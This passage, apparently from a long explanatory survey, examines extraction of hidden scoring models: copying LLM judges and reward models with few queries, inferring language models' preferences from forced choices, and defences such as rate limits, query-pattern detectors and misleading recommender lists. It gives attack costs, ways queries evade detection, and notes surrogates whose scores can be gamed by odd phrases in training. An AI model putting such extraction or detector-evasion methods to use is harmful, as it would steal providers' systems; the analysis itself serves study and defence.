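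The smaller differences may be chance. In a separate comparison of surrogate sizes, what appears to be the same method and surrogate ranked GPT4All replies correctly 58.9 percent of the time, not 63.5 percent. That difference is larger than nearly every effect in the table. The smoothing results also raise doubts. The paper attributes smoothing's success to letting λ adjust during training, which did 3.4 points better on Alpaca rankings than fixing λ at 0.1. But λ started at 0.1, and its learning rate (0.000005) was so low that it could hardly have moved in a training run of this length.

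Sun and colleagues varied the query budget from 0.5 to 10 percent of the available questions. At 0.5 percent, the surrogate already matched about half of the judge's grades to within one point and more than 70 percent of its verdicts on pairs. Larger budgets improved all three measures, but grading improved the least.

A larger surrogate helped more. The table shows results for copying GPT-5.4 on Alpaca with Qwen3 surrogates of different sizes, all trained by adjusting a small number of added parameters.

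| Surrogate's parameters | Same verdict on a pair | Same order of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 80.4% | 52.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 76.9% | 61.1% |
| 4 billion | 87.8% | 68.8% |
| 8 billion | 88.5% | 71.4% |
| 32 billion | 90.4% | 77.7% |

### How much of the agreement comes from copying?

A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, so 600 grades carry at most about 2,000 bits. That is far too little to teach a model what makes a reply accurate or helpful. The surrogate must already have most of its ability to judge before the first query, and the grades mainly adjust it to the target's standards. The gains from larger surrogates are consistent with this explanation.

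Sun and colleagues compare JudgeStealer only with other ways of using the judge's answers. As with the search ranker, there is no baseline for how often a model trained only on public data agrees with the same judge. If a public 4-billion-parameter judge already agreed with GPT-5.4 on 80 percent of pairs, the 87.8 percent in the table would be a gain of about 8 points.

Random guessing gives lower but still useful baselines. A random guess at the winner of a pair is right about half the time if ties are rare, and a random ordering of three replies is right about one time in six. A random grade from 1 to 10 falls within one point of another random grade 28 percent of the time. A constant guess can do much better if the judge's grades bunch together. If a judge gives 60 percent of replies a 7, 8 or 9, a surrogate that always outputs 8 scores 60 percent on the paper's headline measure for grading.

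Some competing methods scored below chance. One surrogate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched only 1.9 percent of Claude's verdicts on pairs, far fewer than random guessing would. Such a surrogate probably failed to answer in the expected format or called almost everything a tie. Outscoring it shows that JudgeStealer's surrogates can follow the instructions for all three tasks, which is a much weaker result than copying a judge's preferences.

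Easy pairs probably raise the agreement too. The 25 models that wrote the replies ranged from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so many pairs compared a strong model's reply with a very weak model's. If 60 percent of pairs were easy, and the surrogate matched the judge on 97 percent of those but only 72 percent of the rest, overall agreement would be 87 percent. Someone choosing between two good replies would still get only 72 percent agreement. Reporting agreement separately for pairs with small and large grade differences would show whether this is happening.

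The judge's inconsistency, by contrast, limits how high the agreement can go. Sun and colleagues collected the judgments in advance and gave each method the same ones, which kept the comparison fair, but they didn't measure how often a judge gives the same judgment when asked again about these pairs.

The test sets for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V4 Pro were also small. All the grading results for these two judges, with random querying and with JudgeStealer, are multiples of 1/150, which suggests that each test used about 150 replies. If so, the 73.3 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points.

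### What grades leave out

A surrogate that learned the derived comparisons perfectly would match the direct ones only about 88.7 percent of the time on average. In practice, a surrogate can exceed this figure. A grade that is one point too high by chance produces wrong comparisons, but training on many replies can average out such errors and bring the surrogate closer to the judge's direct verdicts than its training labels were. This may be how the 32-billion-parameter surrogate reached 90.4 percent, although 88.7 percent is an average and GPT-5.4's own figure may be higher.

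Ties probably cause some of the mismatch. Two good replies can easily both get an 8, and JudgeStealer then records a tie even if the judge would have picked a winner. A service that graded to one decimal place would avoid most such ties and give the outsider more information with each answer.

Averaging can't recover a bias that never affects the grades, such as position bias, so the derived comparisons don't contain it. A judge with a position bias of 8.3 percentage points, the figure given earlier for GPT-5.4, would disagree with a surrogate that ignored position on at least 8.3 percent of verdicts if both saw every pair in both orders. JudgeStealer checks the surrogate's comparisons for position bias when it chooses questions, but it then asks the judge for grades, which can't show whether the judge has the same bias.

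An outsider who wants fidelity would have to measure the bias separately, by sending some direct comparisons in both orders.

### Copying reward models

UniRRM gives each reply a continuous score from 1 to 5, and it can also pick the better of two replies or the best of several. Sun and colleagues tested it only on Alpaca. The results below are for the Qwen3-1.7B surrogate.

| Measure | Random querying | Best other method | JudgeStealer |
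|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in score | 1.06 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Same verdict on a pair | 76.7% | 77.7% | 83.6% |
| Same best reply | 74.0% | 75.8% | 79.7% |

The Llama-3.2-1B surrogate did worse, with an average error of 0.86 and agreement of 76.6 percent on pairs and 70.0 percent on the best reply. So the one reward model in the study was about as easy to copy as the LLM judges, but the copied scores were not precise. An error of 0.64 is 16 percent of the scale's range. Lion, which generates difficult instructions for the surrogate, had an error within 0.02 of JudgeStealer's.

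Developers also use large models' judgments to train reward models without trying to imitate one particular judge. *RM-R1* (2025) describes reward models whose training includes data from OpenAI and Claude models. *RM-Distiller* (2026) describes a similar use of a general language model given written criteria such as honesty, relevance and completeness. As in extraction, information passes from one model to another, but the aim is accuracy. *RM-R1* evaluates its models on public preference benchmarks, including RewardBench, which don't measure how often a reward model agrees with the models that helped to train it.

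An outsider may have no access to the reward model, because many developers use one only during training. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tries to recover a reward function from the behaviour of a language model trained with it. The method searches for a reward function that scores the model's harmless replies from after training above its toxic replies from before training by a clear margin. The recovered functions separated toxic from harmless text with 84.2 percent accuracy for a model with 70 million parameters and 88.5 percent for one with 410 million.

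These figures can't be compared with JudgeStealer's. Many different reward functions would prefer harmless text to toxic text, so a function that separates the two may not order two harmless replies as the original would. The experiment still shows that withholding a reward model doesn't keep its broad preferences secret, since others can infer them from the model trained on it.

### Why LoRD suits judges poorly

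Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, use pairs of preferred and rejected replies to copy how a language model writes. The hidden model never compares anything. It answers each prompt once, and the surrogate constructs the pairs around that answer:

1. The surrogate writes two replies of its own to the same prompt.
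2. As training moves the surrogate towards the hidden model's answer, the method checks which of the two replies has gained more probability.
3. It labels that reply as preferred and the other as rejected. If the preferred reply is still too unlikely, the hidden model's answer takes its place.
4. Training then raises the probability of the preferred reply and of the hidden model's answer relative to the rejected reply.

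The idea is that if a reply's probability rises along with that of the hidden model's answer, the two are probably similar. The surrogate can then learn from several acceptable wordings, even though the hidden model supplied only one.

Liang and colleagues copied GPT-3.5-turbo with an 8-billion-parameter surrogate. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the hidden model scored 82.8 percent and the surrogate scored 62.2 percent before extraction. With 64 queries, plain imitation of the answers raised the surrogate's score to 76.0 percent, and LoRD raised it to 78.5 percent. In translation from Czech with 16 queries, the two methods scored nearly the same.

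In Sun and colleagues' tests, LoRD's Qwen3-1.7B surrogates agreed with the hidden judges on an average of 51 percent of pairs, about the same as chance. This may be because grades leave little to explore. The LoRD paper's argument for needing fewer queries rests on the huge number of possible replies. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^N possible replies of N tokens, and the surrogate's own attempts can cover some that the hidden model never wrote. A judge's grade has only ten possible values and no alternative wordings. If the judge gives an 8 and the surrogate writes 3 and 5, both answers are wrong, and learning to prefer the 5 adds little to what the 8 already taught it.

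Even for ordinary text, LoRD's advantage seems to depend on the conditions. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave six extraction methods the same budget of 1,000 queries and had each copy a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one. Plain imitation averaged 61.1 percent on six tests of ability, and LoRD averaged 57.4 percent. Plain imitation also produced text closer to the hidden model's. Raising the budget to 10,000 queries didn't reliably help, and it made the text from plain imitation much less similar to the hidden model's. None of these tests involved judging.

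### Would a copied judge be useful for training?

Sun and colleagues measured agreement with the hidden judge but did not train a model with a surrogate's scores, so it remains an open question whether 87 percent agreement is enough for such training.

High agreement on ordinary replies is weak evidence here, because training favors the replies that the surrogate scores highest. Suppose one reply in a hundred contains an odd phrase that greatly raises the surrogate's score but doesn't affect the hidden judge's. About 2 percent of random pairs include exactly one such reply, and in about half of those pairs both judges would prefer the same reply anyway. The flaw therefore lowers pairwise agreement by only about 1 point. But if a developer generates 100 replies and keeps the one the surrogate scores highest, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one contains the phrase and that the surrogate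 picks it. Training a model on the surrogate's scores would teach it to use the phrase all the time.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised replies against the smaller ones. The smaller models were in effect surrogates of the large one. With more optimisation, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. A surrogate can thus be a useful training signal for a while, but its own score doesn't show when to stop. An outsider could check by occasionally sending new replies to the hidden judge, though this would take more queries.

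*Insights from the Inverse* trained a language model with a recovered reward function and reports lower losses for the 70-million-parameter version. A lower loss shows that training made progress towards its objective, but not that the original reward function would score the new model's replies higher, which is what would matter for extraction.

Training also tends to compare replies from a single model, which are usually closer in quality than replies from 25 models. Agreement on Sun and colleagues' pairs may therefore overstate how well a surrogate would do in training. Many training methods use the size of the score difference as well as its direction, so an average error of more than one point on a ten-point scale could matter even when the surrogate picks the right winner.

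A copied judge needs less precision to compare whole systems than to match individual verdicts. Suppose the hidden judge prefers model X to model Y on 60 percent of questions, and the surrogate reverses 15 percent of its verdicts at random. The surrogate will then prefer X on 57 percent of questions (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15), so with enough questions X will still come out ahead. If the surrogate's errors instead favour longer replies, and Y writes longer ones, Y could come out ahead however many questions the outsider uses.

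## Can forced choices recover what a language model prefers?

An outsider can also ask a language model to choose between states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or seeing global poverty fall by 10 percent. The hidden score function is then whatever orders the model's choices. Here a model "prefers" an outcome if it tends to choose that outcome, whether or not it wants anything. The surrogate is a list of fitted numbers called *utilities*, which are of little use if they predict only more answers to the same prompt.

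### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes from a set of 500 short descriptions. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. In most experiments they sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and they swapped the order of the outcomes to cancel position bias.

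The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about each one ten times in both orders would take about 2.5 million queries. The team used adaptive querying instead:

1. Start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often.
2. Fit Thurstone's model to the answers, which gives each outcome a mean utility and a variance.
3. Among the pairs not yet asked about, pick those whose means are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons.
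4. Query those pairs, fit the model again, and repeat.

For the same number of queries, this predicted answers more accurately than random pairs did.

The team mainly tested whether the utilities predicted the favourite in pairs left out of the fit. Accuracy rose with the models' capability, measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Cycles also became rarer, making up less than 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. The team also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

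Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and 88.9 percent in the worst of the 28 cases. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because three of the sets described numbers of lives saved, and a surrogate that picked the larger number would often be right. The fourth set, of government policies, had no such shortcut, and accuracy on it averaged 92.1 percent.

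### How a slight lean becomes a large exchange rate

The result that later drew criticism concerned the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives saved and U is the fitted utility. They then worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives matched one Japanese life.

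Such a ratio can come from a strong preference or a weak one. If both countries have the same a, the ratio is exp((b_Japan − b_US)/a), so it equals ten when the gap in b is 2.3 times a. If the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1, a model with this ratio and a = 1 would choose to save one Japanese life over one American life about 99 percent of the time. With a = 0.2, it would do so only 68 percent of the time. When a is small, the model's choices barely respond to the number of lives, so even a slight preference for one country can produce a large exchange rate.

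### Adding a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking of countries. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. One had four points, all favouring one country or the other. The other had five, with "No preference" in the middle. They asked about every pair in both orders, three times each.

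GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in 100 percent of comparisons, and every country scored 0.50.

Mazeika and colleagues had already tested other changes to the prompt on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, and put long software logs before the question. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions. But every version still forced a choice between two options, so these tests don't address Khan and colleagues' objection. Mazeika and colleagues do note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one population to another if asked outright, but they treat the pattern of forced choices as the more revealing evidence.

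The two findings are compatible. A model might report no preference whenever the gap between two utilities is small, while a forced choice still shows which option it prefers. Training could also have taught GPT-4o to declare all lives equal whenever the format allows. Unequal numbers would help to separate these explanations. A model that values lives equally should pick ten American lives over one Japanese life, even when it is offered a neutral option. If it answers "No preference", it either values one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives or gives a stock reply to questions about nationality. Comparing a thousand American lives with one Japanese life would show which.

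Other format changes also affected the answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of the text of an answer, often shifted the average response by more than the standard deviation between the countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same study had the models judge 600 pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. The researchers tested four changes to the method, one at a time: having the models rate letters separately instead of side by side, altering the number of points on the scale, asking for reasons first, and changing the role in the prompt from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach. Altering the number of points significantly shifted the ratings on five of the six cultural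 dimensions, and each of the other changes did so on three.

In a follow-up, *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested neutral answers on many more models. They asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs, and inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. They then measured the correlation between the two rankings, with and without the extra answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends".

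When the abstract comparisons allowed the extra answers, the models chose them between 48 and 100 percent of the time. Leaving those answers out raised the correlation with forced choices in the dilemmas, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B, presumably because the model leaned clearly in the comparisons that remained. But when the dilemmas also allowed the extra answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Few decisive answers were left to rank in that case, so the low correlation is weak evidence that the models' stated values conflict with their choices. It does show that the correlation depends heavily on the options offered.

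### Why always picking A is different from indifference

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, which makes a position bias look like indifference. The table shows how often three imaginary models choose outcome X over outcome Y.

| Model | X listed first | X listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
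| Mildly prefers X but strongly favours the first option | 97% | 8% | 52% |

The third model would choose X 62 percent of the time if it had no position bias. Averaging the log-odds, as described earlier, would recover that figure from enough answers. With only ten answers in each order, however, the third model would give exactly the same results as the second about one time in three.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model forced to choose picks the same letter in both orders of the options, it is expressing indifference between them. For example, GPT-4o picked A in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They also found that, across a wide range of models, utilities predicted held-out choices better when choices were averaged over the two orders.

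But a fixed bonus for the first option would produce the same results. It would decide close comparisons and lose to large differences, and averaging over both orders would improve the predictions by cancelling it. True indifference should end when either option improves slightly. If a car and $3,000 were equal in value to the model, then $3,500 should beat the car in both orders. If the model still picked whichever option came first, the position bonus would be worth more than $500. Testing sums between $1,000 and $10,000 would show the range in which order decides the choice, and so how many dollars the bonus is worth.

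Position bias can also distort the link between coherence and capability. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between questions and between job tasks. For the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67), and the correlation weakened only to −0.60 when the researchers excluded models with strong position bias. For the job tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be chance. The researchers prefer the figures for all the models, since cyclic choices are incoherent whatever their cause. But the cause matters to an outsider, because a surrogate can correct for a uniform position bias with one extra number.

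### Turning choices into rules

A list of 500 utilities doesn't explain why one outcome ranks above another. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) summarises comparisons as a short list of plain-language principles, called a constitution. A language model proposes principles that could explain the choices. The method then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests how well these account for the data, and discards the ones that do badly.

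The aim is to find the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

agreement(c) = share of pairs where a language model following c makes the original choice.

This reconstruction accuracy is a form of fidelity, with a language model plus a page of rules as the surrogate. As with copied judges, the accuracy needs a baseline, because the language model would match many of the choices without any rules. High agreement also doesn't show that the rules caused the choices. If longer replies are usually more detailed, "prefer the longer reply" and "prefer the more detailed reply" may score about the same, and only pairs that separate length from detail could distinguish them.

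Wang and colleagues produced a readable summary a different way. They had language models label 514 questions with 15 features, such as the tone of the question or whether an honest answer would be unwelcome, and estimated how much each feature changed a model's choices when the others stayed the same. By these estimates, a model would choose a clean question over an otherwise identical obscene one about 94 percent of the time. It would choose a question whose honest answer wouldn't be unwelcome over one whose honest answer would be very unwelcome about 86 percent of the time. The models often disagreed about the labels, and effects estimated with each model's own labels had a correlation of only 0.64 with those estimated from the majority's labels.

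### Do stated choices predict behaviour?

A model's stated choices predict its advice well. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured five models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations. They first checked the measurement by having each model rank 36 of the recipients directly. These rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the order from pairwise comparisons. A single ranked-list query can therefore recover much of the order that 630 comparisons would give.

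The models were then asked, in separate queries, which of two recipients a user should give to. Their advice correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. That question closely resembles the original one, and the prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences. A question about how to divide $100,000 among the recipients was less similar to the original, but the correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

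The preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. When a correct answer to a reading question would supposedly earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. On tasks that required several steps and tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect for any model.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a promised outcome affected the quality of a model's writing. Their seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In each of 8,400 pairs of prompts, the promised outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three LLM judges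 compared the two entries in both orders without seeing the promises. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could detect the difference.

| First prompt against second prompt | Entries from the first prompt that won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
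| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The margin of error on the first figure is 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but not one as large as the others. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, the models again ranked lives in sub-Saharan Africa above lives in Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims above Christians. These were the same kinds of preference that had caused alarm. Knowing the rankings would not have helped an outsider predict which essay was better.

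The last row of the table shows that a promised outcome can affect the writing. The researchers picked the harmful outcomes themselves, choosing things that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the drop in quality may reflect that training more than any model's particular ranking. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a multi-step task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Persistence could change even where success rates do not.

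### Learning from choices that matter

To predict a model's decisions, an outsider can fit the surrogate to decisions instead of stated preferences. Wang and colleagues moved in this direction by still offering two options in a prompt but making each model carry out the task it chose. At a given output length, most models were more inclined to pick the shorter of two assignments when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors.

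Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred language models' preferences from their medical decisions. They asked each model for the probability that a patient was ill. In a separate query, they asked the model to diagnose illness, rule it out, or defer. They then estimated how heavily the model must weigh each kind of error to make the decisions it did.

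To see how this works, leave out the option to defer. If p is the probability of illness, c_FN the cost of missing an illness and c_FP the cost of a false alarm, diagnosing illness has the lower expected cost when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

A model that weighed a missed illness four times as heavily as a false alarm should diagnose illness whenever p, the probability of illness, is above 20 percent. If it does so only above 50 percent, it is weighing the two errors equally in its decisions, whatever it reports about its priorities. As with other comparisons, the decisions reveal only the ratio of the two weights.

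Yamin and colleagues found that costs inferred in this way fit the models' decisions substantially better than the costs the models stated. All the models tested, including GPT-5, struggled to describe the trade-offs that their own decisions implied. The method depends on the stated probabilities. If a model reports 30 percent but decides as if the probability were 60 percent, the method will treat the difference as part of the model's preferences.

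*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap between dedicated preference questions and strategic games. Models showed more concern for others and for the environment in the questions, and in the games they favoured their own payoff more than their answers had predicted. Choices in one game helped predict choices in another. The fit included a measure of how reliably a model picks its best option, because the same move can come from carelessness or selfishness.

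Forced choices recover more than a model's answer to one exact prompt, since the utilities persist under translation and relabelling and carry over to the advice the model gives. But they don't give a general account of what drives a model, and they describe only the version the outsider queried. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,196 preference questions to imitate a simulated assembly of citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent, so modest further training can make an outsider's list of utilities out of date.

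## How far do rate limits, prices and defences hold extraction back?

Most services limit how fast a customer can send queries and charge for the answers. Suppose an LLM judge accepts 60 queries a minute, each about 1,000 tokens long, and answers each with a single letter or grade. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the judges that Sun and colleagues later copied, in 2025 at $3 per million input tokens, so a query of this size would cost about 0.3 cents.

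| Task | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a judge with JudgeStealer | 600 | 10 minutes | $2 |
| Rank 1,000 items from error-free answers, at the counting bound | 8,530 | 2.4 hours | $26 |
| Compare every pair of the 1,000 items once | 499,500 | 5.8 days | $1,500 |
| Repeat each of the 8,530 comparisons 65 times | 554,450 | 6.4 days | $1,660 |
| Rank the items reliably by majority vote when the better one wins 60 percent of the time | 4.2 million | 49 days | $12,600 |

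With 65 repeats at a 60 percent win rate, about 430 of the 8,530 majority votes would still be wrong. The last row shows what it takes to remove those errors by voting alone.

Queries cost more when the judge explains its verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's output cost $15 per million tokens at launch, so a judge that wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict would cost about 1 cent per query, and the ranking in the second row would cost about $90. Simple prediction services are far cheaper. At the 2016 Amazon price for the digit classifier, which was a hundredth of a cent per answer, all 499,500 comparisons would cost $50. None of these sums would deter a company that wanted the result.

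### Waiting for each answer

The times in the table hold only if the outsider always has the next query ready. With an adaptive method they often don't, because they need the last answer to choose the next query. If each answer takes two seconds and the outsider sends one query at a time, they send only 30 of the 60 queries allowed each minute, and 8,530 comparisons take 4.7 hours.

This delay slows merge sort only slightly because merge sort can run several merges at once. Only the final merge has to run alone, and its 999 comparisons take 33 minutes instead of 17. As a result, sorting 1,000 items takes up to 2.8 hours instead of 2.5.

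An outsider can send more queries in order to wait for answers fewer times, but under a rate limit the extra queries usually take longer than the waiting they avoid. The two-round method described earlier needs about 59,000 comparisons, which take about 16 hours at 60 a minute. It saves time only when answers are slow, as with the service in the earlier example that returned each batch the next day.

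### Which goals a limit blocks

A limit on queries per minute stops an outsider from reaching a goal only if they run out of money or the hidden model changes before they finish. Suppose the provider replaces the model every 90 days. At 60 queries a minute, one customer can send 7.8 million queries in that time, enough for every task in the table. That is too few to rank a million items, which takes at least 18 million comparisons, or 208 days. It is also fewer than the 10 million comparisons in the upper estimate for finding a near-best input with ten features under Bradley–Terry noise.

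A daily cap can be much stricter. At 500 queries a day, the customer gets 45,000 in 90 days. Comparing all the pairs would take 2.7 years, and the 65 repeats would take three years. But ranking the 1,000 items from error-free answers would take about 17 days, and copying a judge with 600 queries would take two days. Finding an item in the top 1 percent of a catalogue takes 298 comparisons, which is less than one day's allowance. A cap of this size therefore blocks brute force and heavy repetition, delays an efficient sort, and barely affects someone who wants a rough surrogate or one good input.

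The same cap would also slow down honest customers. A developer who wants to compare every pair of 20 chatbots on 500 questions needs 95,000 comparisons, which take 26 hours at 60 a minute but 190 days at 500 a day.

For a recommender, the effect of a daily cap depends on whether the service counts click histories or lists. With a cap of 500 a day, Yue and colleagues' film experiment would take ten days if the service counted histories and more than five years if it counted lists.

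### Detecting unusual queries

Providers can also look for customers whose queries resemble an attack. PRADA, which Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, was an early detector of such attacks on classifiers. It records each customer's queries and measures how far each new one is from earlier queries that received the same label. Sun and colleagues explain that the distances between natural queries should roughly follow a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm when a statistical test shows that a customer's distances depart too far from that curve.

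The earlier search for a relevance weight of 0.7 shows a pattern that stands out because ordinary customers don't query this way. The outsider tested 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875, and would go on to 0.71875 and 0.703125. From the third test on, the distance to the nearest earlier test with the same winner halves each time, from 0.125 to 0.063, 0.031 and 0.016.

Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA caught all the earlier extraction attacks without false alarms, but those attacks targeted classifiers and relied heavily on artificial inputs. JudgeStealer takes its questions from public collections of ordinary instructions, so a distance test like PRADA's has less to detect. Detection is also difficult for recommenders. Zhang and Chen (2024) point out in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* that an abnormal sequence of clicks is hard to define because real users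 behave so irregularly.

SEAT, which Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner published in 2021, learns its own measure of similarity and uses it to find accounts that send many closely related queries, so that the provider can cancel them. In their tests, SEAT multiplied the cost of extraction by 3.8 to 16 for attackers who knew about the defence and adapted to it. If the same factors applied to the 2.4-hour ranking task, it would take between 9 and 38 hours.

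Many honest users of LLM judges send queries that look like extraction. A team that tests its chatbot every night may send 10,000 replies to a judge with the same grading instructions. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic listed the hallmarks of a distillation attack as massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training. The nightly test has the volume and the repetition, and its content might also be valuable for training.

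If extraction is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than extractors. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone extracting the model. A test that flagged every such account and 0.1 percent of the rest would flag about ten honest accounts for each extractor's account. A provider that automatically closed flagged accounts would lose many good customers, so it needs other evidence. Anthropic says it also used request metadata, payment details and the timing of traffic.

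### A limit on what detectors can prove

In 2023 Ari Karchmer proved that detectors of this kind can't give a general guarantee. He considered defences that use only the statistics of a customer's queries, and required them to let honest customers use the model freely while stopping anyone who is extracting it. He showed that no efficient defence can do both for models that a decision tree of moderate size can compute, unless a common assumption in cryptography is false.

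The assumption concerns a puzzle in which the solver must find hidden bits, each 0 or 1, from clues about whether the sum of some of the bits is odd or even. A random share of the clues are wrong. Ordinary algebra would find the bits quickly if every clue were right, but nobody knows a fast method that works despite the errors, and cryptographers assume that none exists. Karchmer used this difficulty to construct an extraction method whose queries look ordinary to any efficient test. The outsider keeps a secret that makes the answers informative.

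The theorem describes what is possible in the worst case. It doesn't show that JudgeStealer or any other practical attack would escape PRADA, and it doesn't cover evidence from outside the queries, such as shared payment details. A strict cap on queries still works, because the outsider has to send the queries however innocent they look.

### Charging for information with computing time

Adam Dziedzic, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a customer's computer should have to solve a puzzle before it can read each answer. The puzzle takes many guesses to solve but almost no time to check. The service makes it harder for queries that reveal more information about the model. It estimates how much a query reveals with methods from *differential privacy*, a mathematical theory of how much an output discloses about the data behind it.

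The answers don't change, so nobody gets a worse prediction. In the team's experiments on classifiers, the defence multiplied the computing needed for extraction by up to 100, and for regular use by at most about two. A hundredfold delay would turn the 2.4-hour ranking task into ten days. An outsider with many computers could solve puzzles in parallel, but an adaptive method would still have to solve one before choosing the next question.

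For a ranker, puzzle difficulty would be hard to set fairly. Comparisons between close rivals reveal the most about the model, but an honest developer choosing between two good replies sends them too, and so would get harder puzzles than someone who compared good replies with nonsense.

### Training a recommender to mislead its copies

A recommender returns only a list, so its provider has no scores to blur. Zhang and Chen instead train the hidden model to produce lists that are hard to learn from. Their method is called Gradient-based Ranking Optimization, or GRO, and it minimises

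(the hidden model's loss) − (the surrogate's loss),

where the hidden model's loss measures how badly it predicts what users choose. The provider can't see the outsider's surrogate, so it trains a stand-in, called the student, on the same lists. The student uses essentially the same margin loss that Yue and colleagues used for their surrogates.

Training a network requires gradients, but a list changes in jumps. An item can move from third place to second, but it can't move up by a hundredth of a place. GRO therefore writes the list as a *swap matrix*, with a row for each position and a column for each item. The entry is 1 where an item holds a position and 0 elsewhere. For a catalogue of four items, the list B, A, C becomes:

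| Position | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the student gives A a score of 1.5, B 2.0, C 1.0 and D 0.2. Multiplying the matrix by these scores puts them in list order: 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. With margins of 0.5 between neighbours and 1 between listed and unlisted items, the student's loss is only 0.2, because it has nearly learned the list. If the hidden model returned C, A, B instead, the loss would be 2.2.

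GRO looks for such changes in four steps:

1. The hidden model ranks items for a user's history, and the method writes the list as a swap matrix.
2. The student's scores and the matrix together give the student's loss.
3. The method calculates how a small change in each entry would affect that loss, and builds a new matrix with a 1 in the places that would raise it most.
4. Training moves the hidden model's lists towards the new matrix, while still rewarding the model for predicting users' choices.

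Zhang and Chen tested GRO on three public data sets. They report that surrogates of the protected models performed much worse, while the protected models remained useful. A defence can lower a surrogate's accuracy and its agreement with the hidden model by different amounts.

The student has the same architecture as the hidden model, which Zhang and Chen regard as the worst case for the defender. But the outsider might use a different loss, such as the Plackett–Luce loss in Sim4Rec, and lists designed to mislead training with one loss may work less well against another.

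Honest users see the altered lists too. In the example, a shopper who wants B finds it third instead of first. The lists that would mislead a surrogate most are also likely to be poor recommendations, so the provider has to decide how much worse it will let its recommendations get.

### Rounding and blurring scores

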